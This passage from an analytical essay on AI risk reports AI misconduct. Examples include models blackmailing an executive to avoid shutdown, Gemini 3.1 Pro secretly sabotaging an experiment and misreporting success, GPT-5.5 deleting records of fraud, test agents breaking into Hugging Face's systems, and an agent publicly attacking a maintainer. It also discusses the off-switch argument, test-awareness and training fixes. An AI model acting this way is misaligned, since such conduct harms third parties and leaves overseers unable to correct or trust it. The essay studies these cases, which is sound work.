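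The transcripts fit Kaplan's view in one respect, since METR and Redwood found agents preoccupied with a scoring system and reported nothing resembling a revolt against exploitation. But Bostrom and Omohundro don't predict a revolt either. They expect harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and the agents attacked Hugging Face only because they thought doing so could help them pass.

### A program that did what its task rewarded?

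Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, offers a plainer explanation in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*: AI models will pursue their goal by any means available unless someone trains them not to. OpenAI gave its agents a hacking test, trained them to be persistent and removed the filters that discourage hacking, so their hacking is hardly surprising. In its first statement, OpenAI similarly called the models "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

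This explains the agents' persistence well, but "did what its task rewarded" is not quite accurate, because the attack earned them nothing. They were pursuing what they believed the scorer would reward, based on a document that did not describe OpenAI's version of the test. Some agents also drifted away from their tasks altogether. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, meaning work for the group. OpenAI thinks this cooperation spread from exercises in which it had trained agents to work together. If so, the agents applied a general habit from training where nobody wanted it.

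The explanations from Cotra, Khlaaf and Cappos are compatible. Weak security let the agents out and kept OpenAI from noticing, while training and an impossible test gave them a reason to leave. The explanations conflict mainly over what to expect next. If Khlaaf is right, companies can prevent a repeat by following good engineering practice, but if Cotra is right, agents will keep getting better at avoiding whatever controls the companies build.

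### AI in human hands

No person chose Hugging Face as a target, but people could direct similar agents at targets they choose. OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to become as capable soon. It warns that attackers who use them will work faster, on a larger scale and with better coordination than human hackers do now.

Runaway agents and a criminal's agents can look the same to a victim. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it could not tell whether someone had bypassed a commercial model's safety rules or used a freely available model that had none. It wrote that AI makes a sustained attack cheaper to run. A criminal with similar agents would have had more reason to hide from people than OpenAI's agents did.

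Defenders can use the same skills. During the review of the incident, OpenAI's models found more flaws in software that the agents had exploited, which OpenAI reported to the software's maker. OpenAI also added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models. After its trouble with commercial safety filters, Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack. Criminals can download such a model too, so the advantage may go to whichever side finds a flaw first.

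### How much harm there has been

OpenAI's agents were not superintelligent, yet they broke into the systems of a company that had no part in their test. AI agents can therefore cause serious harm in practice without being superintelligent. The harm would have been far worse if the agents had broken into a hospital or a bank to get what they needed.

No event so far has been anywhere near large enough to threaten civilisation. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than $1 trillion of damage, while Hugging Face repaired its systems and stayed in business. Treating any of these events as a small version of the catastrophe some people expect requires further assumptions about the goals and abilities of more capable agents.

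The lack of a catastrophe is also weak evidence about those agents. METR's investigators had never seen agents make a sophisticated attempt to cover up their misbehaviour before July, so a similar review at the start of the year would have missed one of the most worrying things agents went on to do.

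## Whether AI will pass human ability, and how fast

Past incidents can't show how capable later agents will be. Alexander expects AI to become better than people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of. People who agree with Alexander still disagree about how soon AI will get there, because nobody knows how much AI can speed up its own development.

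### Whether abilities improve together

Alexander argues from the trend in OpenAI's models that AI will at some point pass human intelligence. GPT-6, a recent model, is more intelligent than GPT-3, he writes, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He sees no reason to place the limit just below the human level, so he thinks the argument doesn't need a theory of what intelligence is.

Alexander also brings up Pinker's earlier predictions. In 2022 the two debated language models with Aaronson and the psychologist Gary Marcus. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 got the trophy question right. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the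 evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

This record is a reason to trust Pinker's next forecast less, but it doesn't show where progress will stop, so he could still be right.

Alexander uses evidence from psychology to answer the claim that intelligence isn't a quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number, which psychologists call *g*, predicts a good part of a person's results on all of them. Alexander notes that Pinker has written about this himself. Researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and primates, and comparisons between species, including birds, suggest that some animals are better than others at mental tasks in general. Chimpanzees, for example, are more intelligent than mice. Alexander adds that the number of neurons may explain much of the difference between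 species. He sees the same pattern in AI models, whose skills have improved together.

A general factor describes how scores vary together, but it doesn't show that one thing produces them all. Countries with good hospitals also tend to have good schools and roads because wealth pays for all three, even though hospitals and roads are very different things. For AI models, computing power and training data may have a similar role to wealth. If so, the skills that improve together will be the ones that more computing power and data can improve, and a skill that depends on something else could improve more slowly.

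In his November 2026 reply, Pinker again called intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir, according to Robbins. That view leads Robbins to ask Alexander, "Smarter at what?"

Extra intelligence might also stop being useful beyond some point. Hanania wrote an article on diminishing returns to intelligence and published the email discussion with Pinker that followed (*Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*). Some tasks clearly have such a limit. A superintelligence couldn't beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, or predict a fair coin toss better than a child could. But in chess, programs became far better than the best human players. Nobody can tell in advance which important tasks are like chess, so we need evidence for each kind of work separately.

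### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a limit on how far the number of primes below any given value can stray from a standard estimate. Proving it became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics and one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He wrote its 17 million lines in Lean, the proof-checking language that OpenAI used for its Navier–Stokes result.

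Volunteers also had to confirm that Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis itself, because a computer can correctly check a proof of the wrong statement. Experts had already written the hypothesis in Lean as part of Mathlib, a public library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this version exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. The communities certified it the day after its release.

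Few people had expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, Kai Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

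The proof is strong evidence that AI can help produce mathematics beyond anything people had managed alone, but weaker evidence about what AI can do without an expert. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

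Yudkowsky responded with alarm, calling this the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and comparing it to a private company announcing a million tons of enriched uranium. Kai Williams takes the possibility of dangerously advanced AI seriously, but suggests that the kind of intelligence that proves theorems may instead not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The same models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

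### Forty-nine calculations out of fifty

Theoretical physics is a useful next test because it combines mathematics with judgement about the physical world. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in fields from fluid flow to black holes. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring field would take much longer. AI agents had to solve them without hints, but could search the internet and write programs.

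OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, for less than $3 each on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Chandra and colleagues initially thought Astra had failed several more, but when they checked with the specialists, the mistakes turned out to be in the specialists' solutions. The one problem Astra failed was to work backwards from a curve to an equation that could produce it. Without internet access, Astra and Opus each solved 46, so they had apparently memorised much of the research literature. Each agent attempted the set only once, so the scores might differ slightly on another attempt.

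Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations, but that this falls well short of surpassing physicists. All 50 problems in the study were "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result using known methods. One, for instance, was to do a calculation in four dimensions that had already been published for five. A physicist reaches that stage only after building a theory, choosing a question worth asking and turning it into something that can be calculated.

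AI agents working alone had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents asked to invent problems dwell on details that physicists find dull. The agents are also poor at noticing that a problem is too hard and switching to an easier but equally interesting one. The physicists could not measure this lack of "taste", and they say other researchers may have had different experiences.

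### A near tie with professional forecasters

Forecasting events such as elections is closer to everyday judgement than writing a proof is, because the forecaster has to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence and nobody can check the forecast when it is made. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that they were now close. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, which gives him an interest in the claim, but the published scores support him.

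*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The professionals had led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by about 20 in the second quarter of 2025.

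People still had an edge as individuals, because four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 finished about 12 points behind the professionals. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from a separate comparison, finding that the gap had probably closed.

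A tie between bots and people is consistent with both sides of the argument. The bots may be overtaking people, as chess programs were when they first drew with grandmasters. Or both teams may be near the limit of what anyone can predict. If the bots take a clear lead over the next few seasons, that will rule out the second explanation.

### Work that depends on experiments, hands or scarce data

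AI systems did all of this work on computers. In mathematics, a program can also check thousands of attempts in an hour, so developers can train a model on its successes and failures. But much of science needs observation and experiment, as Pinker stresses, and this limits how fast it can advance. A more intelligent scientist could choose better drugs to test and waste fewer trials, but would still have to wait five years for the results of a five-year trial.

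AlphaFold shows both the strength and the weakness of this point. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. A laboratory can take months or years to find one such shape by experiment, while AlphaFold often needs only minutes. But it passed people at this task by learning from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out and placed in a public database since 1971. Many other questions, such as how a new material will behave after 30 years of use, have no comparable collection of data.

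Physical skill has a similar problem. The internet holds a huge amount of text but few records of how hard a plumber turns a valve, and robots have to gather such data slowly. But superintelligence means greatly exceeding people at *intellectual* work, so a system could be superintelligent without physical skill. Experiments are a more serious obstacle, because much intellectual work consists of designing them and learning from their results.

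In fields where feedback is slow, evidence of AI's ability is also slow to arrive, so the absence of these fields from the list of 2026's successes doesn't show that models lack the ability. Even an excellent AI drug designer that started work this summer would not have an approved drug yet. The clearest current sign of weakness comes from work that people can judge quickly but a program can't grade. METR's failure to get useful test designs from AI models and the physicists' complaints about the models' taste are both evidence of this weakness.

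The evidence favours Alexander on the direction of progress. Language models have passed apparent limits in arithmetic, research mathematics and forecasting. Pinker's argument better describes the pattern of progress, which will probably remain uneven, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and still behind them in others. How long AI takes to catch up in those fields depends partly on whether it can do the research that would improve it.

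### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the machines would soon leave people far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

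Good's reasoning shows that such a machine could improve on itself, but not that each improvement would come as quickly as the last. Suppose the second improvement takes ten times as much work as the first, and the third takes ten times as much again. If the machine only becomes twice as good each time, its progress will slow, even though it never stops improving. An intelligence explosion depends on whether the machine improves faster than the problems get harder.

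Good also assumed that the process starts with a machine that is already better than everyone at everything. It could start earlier, with AI that gradually takes over AI research while still worse than people at other work. A system that was superhuman only at AI research might then develop the methods needed to surpass people at everything else.

### A simple model of research returns

Economists describe this race with a number, usually called *r*, which is how many times ability doubles when the total amount of research ever done in the field doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research doubles ability twice. If *r* is 0.5, the total research has to quadruple for ability to double once.

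Suppose that AI does all the research, and that a system with twice the ability does twice as much of it each month. Each doubling of ability requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last, but the AI does research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long. The doublings speed up when *r* is 2, each taking about 0.71 times as long as the last, and slow down when *r* is 0.5, each taking twice as long.

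The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings make a system about a thousand times as capable.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17 months | 25 years |
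| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |

The pace depends on whether *r* is above or below 1, and small differences near 1 have a large effect. Raising *r* from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time for ten doublings from 25 years to about six.

The model is a simplification. With *r* at 2, it produces infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point as researchers used up the good ideas or reached physical limits. Researchers also often measure "ability" by how much computing power a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. By that measure, a thousandfold gain would let a company run a thousand times as many copies on the same chips, which is very different from creating one mind that is a thousand times as intelligent.

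Most importantly, AI does not yet do all the research. If AI did 90% of the work on a project instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, the project would still take a tenth as long as before, so progress could be at most ten times as fast. An explosion would require AI to do nearly all the work, including the parts that are hardest to automate.

### Why researchers disagree about *r*

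The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against it in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that it requires extraordinarily fast growth over a long period, and that its supporters have not given strong enough evidence for this. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, and slow steps in the process to hold back the fast ones. He also notes that ability often grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. For decades the computing power available to chess programs grew exponentially, while their ratings rose by roughly the same number of points each year.

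Thorstad's first point draws on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). The number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This does not refute Good. An 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings, and over the same four decades or so, the number of components doubled about 20 times. That makes *r* roughly 5, far above 1, even though ideas became much harder to find. The model already includes increasing difficulty, which prevents an explosion only if it grows faster than the researchers' ability. But the chip figures don't prove that an explosion is likely, because progress in chips also required factories that cost billions of dollars, which better researchers alone could not have replaced.

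Thorstad's point about chess ratings is harder to answer, because it concerns what people should count as a doubling. A program that needs half the computing power to play equally well has doubled its ability by one measure, but its rating has risen by only a modest number of points. If the research that matters depends on something more like the rating, *r* could look high while real progress stayed slow.

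Estimates of *r* for software fall both above and below 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), then at the research group Epoch AI, estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and higher values for some other kinds of software. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in a paper for the research organisation Forethought, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI, with 1.2 as the middle value. They estimated a roughly 60% chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Those odds rest partly on judgement, and their range for *r* covers almost everything from progress that gradually slows to progress that rapidly accelerates.

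Much of the uncertainty comes from computing power. AI research depends on experiments that run on expensive chips. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Over the past decade, the leading companies have hired more people and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress.

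Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to study whether a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion. Their answer depended on what they assumed AI research requires. In one version of their analysis, more researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips, so an explosion remained possible. In another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, adding researchers or chips helped little without more of the other, so a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion.

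### What AI companies report

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published evidence about how much AI contributes to its own development, and at first sight they disagree.

Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to complete autonomy. Near the top of the scale, AI does most of a task from general instructions while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work with complete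 autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

The share of work that AI leads rose strikingly within six months, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. The effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people spend time checking what it produces. The tasks that people still lead may be the ones that decide whether a project succeeds. One Claude model judged the work of another, so anything both models tend to miss would affect the 26% figure.

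Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited in an interview published a month later, on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, whereas in Good's sense the machine would do the designing itself.

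Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI might do a large share of the work while the overall pace stays the same, because the problems have become harder, the company has to wait for chips, or AI has replaced human effort without adding much to it. Things may also have changed between the report and the interview. But the report was meant to measure acceleration, while he was explaining his company's success to the public, so the report deserves more weight.

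Neither company has shown that AI is making AI research accelerate without limit. Anthropic's figure suggests that AI's role in the research is growing quickly, while Google DeepMind's suggests that AI's growing role had not yet made its research much faster. If the doubling time stayed constant while AI took over more and more of the work, that would be a reason to think that *r* is low or that something else is holding progress back.

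### Measurements that would settle the matter

AI companies could provide better evidence of how fast AI is advancing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have, which would reduce the need to take the company's word.

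*r* compares what goes into research with what comes out, so a company can't calculate it from the share of research that AI performs alone. The company would also have to record how much computing power it needed, at different dates, to reach the same score on the same test. If its total research effort doubled while the computing power needed fell to a quarter, *r* would be 2. The company would have to leave out gains that came only from buying more chips. It would also need a fair way to add AI work to human work, which is difficult when one agent can write thousands of pages that nobody uses.

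Experiments could answer the question about chips more directly. A company could give two groups of agents the same computing budget, make one group twice as large, and compare what they discover. It could also assign projects at random to teams with and without AI agents.

Random assignment matters because people judge their own speed badly. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Agents have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is a good reason to be wary of staff and executives' impressions of how much AI speeds up work.

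The most useful tests of the dispute between Alexander and Pinker would come from fields where AI's ability is least proven. For example, specialists and AI systems could each predict which of 100 new drugs will succeed in human trials, and give their predictions to a neutral party. They could also write research proposals, and independent scientists could choose which to fund without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. If AI won these contests as clearly as it now wins at calculation, the claim that its abilities are confined to abstract problems would be hard to defend. If it kept losing them while improving at mathematics, Pinker would have good evidence that intelligence is less general than Alexander supposes.

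## Whether capable agents would pursue ends nobody intended

An AI that outperformed every human researcher might still do only what people asked of it. Pinker and LeCun expect roughly this, and think people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with wanting power.

### Where a wish to dominate would come from

Pinker objected in a 2018 Popular Science article, *We’re told to fear robots*, adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, that intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. He pointed out that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to start carrying off cattle. People combine reasoning with a desire to beat rivals and gather resources, he argued, because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. He thought engineers could just as easily build an AI like the shmoos, cartoon creatures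 that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador conclude from animal behavior that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live largely alone and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. LeCun and Zador also argue that AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

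Bostrom could accept most of this, since Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence is very close to the orthogonality thesis. Pinker's conclusion that a superintelligence need not want to rule people is compatible with Bostrom's that it need not share human goals. The objection works against anyone who thinks ambition comes with intelligence, but Bostrom and Omohundro expect an AI to conflict with people over resources and its own continued operation even if it has no wish to dominate them.

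The contrast between evolved and designed minds also applies poorly to language models, which learn from text written by people. Natural selection shaped those people, so the models may pick up human habits such as rivalry and self-protection without evolving them.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered LeCun and Zador with a simple mathematical model in an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In the model, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, and it has a button that disables the person. Russell pointed out that the robot will press the button, although nobody has given it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

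Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off. If the robot leaves the person alone, it delivers the coffee 99% of the time. If it presses the button, it delivers the coffee every time. Pressing the button is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of being switched off is above zero, provided that pressing it has no downside.

Zador objected that people might retaliate, or build other robots to protect themselves. That would deter only robots that can't avoid being stopped. If pressing the button carries a 5% risk that someone else stops the robot, the robot is more likely to succeed if it leaves the person alone. But if a more capable robot could cut that risk to 0.1%, pressing the button would again be the better choice.

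LeCun thought developers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. If delivering the coffee earns one point and harming a person loses a thousand, the robot will not press the button to remove a 1% risk. He compared leaving out such a penalty to building a car without brakes. He also noted that the robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee.

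A penalty for harming people would not stop the robot from locking the kitchen door so nobody could reach its off switch. Richard Mallah, who also took part in the exchange, argued that there are too many such exceptions to write them all into a goal, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. LeCun answered that developers could add new safeguards as problems appeared, much as societies pass new laws.

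They also disagreed about a real example. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped trying to maximise clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong goal to a system that reached billions of people. The example also supports LeCun, because Facebook noticed the problem and changed the goal. But Facebook's software did not try to prevent the change, and Russell is concerned about systems that would.

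Bengio thought the disagreement was mainly about whether people could handle misalignment. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1% risk to humanity's existence.

Russell's model proves that a harmless goal can give a machine a reason to do harm. It doesn't show that real AI systems pursue one fixed goal single-mindedly. LeCun's solution has a similar gap, because it assumes that developers can write a safeguard into a system's goal. They can't do this directly with today's language models, which acquire whatever goals they have through training. LeCun, however, wants to replace these models with a different kind of AI.

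Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, says the idea may be too vague to have made any meaningful predictions. The claim that resources are useful for many goals doesn't predict how often an agent will break a rule to get them, so researchers have to find that out by experiment.

### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

Pinker also objects to stories in which an AI takes its instructions too literally, such as one that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything in reach, including people. He argues that an AI smart enough to rewire human brains would not make such a basic mistake, because working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. In September 2026 he still gave the paperclip story as his leading example of a preposterous scenario.

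He was largely right about understanding, since current language models usually grasp what a person means even when the wording is loose. But an AI can understand an instruction without acting on it. A salesman on commission may know that a customer wants the cheapest phone contract and still sell her a more expensive one. Similarly, one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote before the attack that it should not harm real systems.

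Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and goals explains how a capable AI can pursue ends nobody intended. If the two are separate, a more intelligent AI will understand people's wishes better but won't necessarily be more inclined to fulfill them. His objection refutes the idea of a brilliant AI that misunderstands what people want, but it doesn't rule out one that understands its makers and pursues a different goal.

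Developers have an advantage when a model better understands what people mean. They can ask it to follow the intention behind a request, which is useful only if the model can work out that intention. They still have to find out whether training makes the model follow it reliably.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested 16 leading models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, a model handled email for a fictional firm and had instructions to pursue a goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model could send messages without anyone's approval.

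Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In other scenarios, models leaked secrets to a competitor or cancelled an emergency call that would have saved an executive's life.

Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, so they had not simply misunderstood what people would want. But the percentages don't show how often AI blackmails people in ordinary use, because Anthropic built the threat, the secret and the deadline into the scenario and left the model few other ways to protect its goal.

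According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has completed the test without resorting to blackmail. This could mean that the models have become safer in general, or only that they have learned not to blackmail executives.

### Which training carried over to new situations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a more technical account of the same work at Anthropic, investigates this difference and suggests that the blackmail came mainly from gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training had used ordinary conversations, with no tools and no actions to take. When the older models had to act as agents, they seem to have fallen back on what they had learned in the first stage of training, from a huge collection of text that included plenty of science fiction about dangerous AI. They may have treated the test as the start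 of a dramatic story. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways. They measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and averaged the three rates.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
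| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour did little to fix the problem. Adding reasons to the examples helped much more. The most efficient examples were those in which a person could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asked the AI for advice. These looked nothing like the test, since the AI faced no temptation itself and took no action.

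The quality of the advice strongly affected the rate of misbehaviour. Claude wrote each answer, then revised it to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without this revision, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefits persisted through later stages of training.

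Training on near-copies of the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but did not improve the model's results on a separate, broader set of automated checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a publicly released model that had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have missed this difference.

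These results give LeCun's side some support, because developers found a problem and corrected it, and the correction carried over to different situations. They also support Russell's worry, since the most direct correction hid the problem more than it solved it. The experiments used older models, and Anthropic was testing its own methods on its own products.

### What newer models still do

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of failure in models from six developers. They placed each model in a workplace simulated by another AI.

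In one scenario, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company. The team planned to remove another AI's internal representations of introspection. The agent had objected that the other AI would then be unable to withdraw its consent, but the project leader overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file's contents with zeros so that the procedure would appear to work but do nothing. It reported that everything had gone well and admitted the truth only when the leader asked directly about unreported changes.

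Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, secretly in 11. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted secretly once. The other ten models never acted secretly in 200 runs, but most sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and then told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in two.

With so few runs, chance could have a large effect. Gemini's 11 secret interventions are consistent with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. A model with none in 20 runs could have a true rate as high as 16%.

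In this scenario, Gemini put its own judgement about the experiment ahead of its instructions and hid what it had done. It was not trying to gain power or avoid a shutdown. An AI can therefore act against its users from a motive that many people would find sympathetic, as well as from a selfish or bizarre one.

In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked for the founder of a failing company, who had moved $35,000 to his own account. In one run it sent investors misleading notices and removed the record of the transfer at his request, though it later refused to falsify the board's minutes. In another run it discovered the fraud, passed information to a lawyer and warned investors after the founder had told it to stop. Training models to be more obedient is not a complete solution, because it might prevent this kind of defiance but make them more likely to help with fraud.

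Lynch and colleagues also describe a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintained open-source software rejected a change that an AI agent had proposed. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting the change.

### Contrived scenarios and suspicious models

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), compares research on AI "scheming" to earlier attempts to teach apes human language. In the 1970s several teams reported that chimpanzees had learned to use signs as words. Later analysis of video recordings suggested that one of them, Nim Chimpsky, was mostly copying his trainers. Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers risk similar mistakes when they rely on striking anecdotes, run too few comparison tests and read human intentions into a model's output. "Scheming" suggests that a model keeps to a plan over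 time, but a transcript may show only one strange action in a contrived story.

Some of this criticism applies to the work of Lynch and colleagues, as they partly acknowledge. They searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its high score may therefore reflect the search as well as the model, and another model's low score may mean only that they had not found a scenario in which it fails. They warn against using the results to rank models.

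The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name also suggests that role-play was part of the problem. But role-play would not make an agent harmless, because an agent playing a blackmailer through a real email account would still send its threats to real people.

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which weakens reassuring results as well as alarming ones. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Suspicion made less difference in the sabotage scenario, where Gemini 3.1 Pro acted secretly in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in four of the other eight. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention a possible test, but a model can suspect a test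 without writing it down.

### From present models to more capable ones

Experiments show that current models sometimes pursue ends nobody intended, in some cases despite recognising that people would object. They also show that developers can greatly reduce a kind of misbehaviour once they know about it. The experiments don't show that any model has a lasting goal of taking power from humanity. People disagree about what these results imply for a much more capable system.

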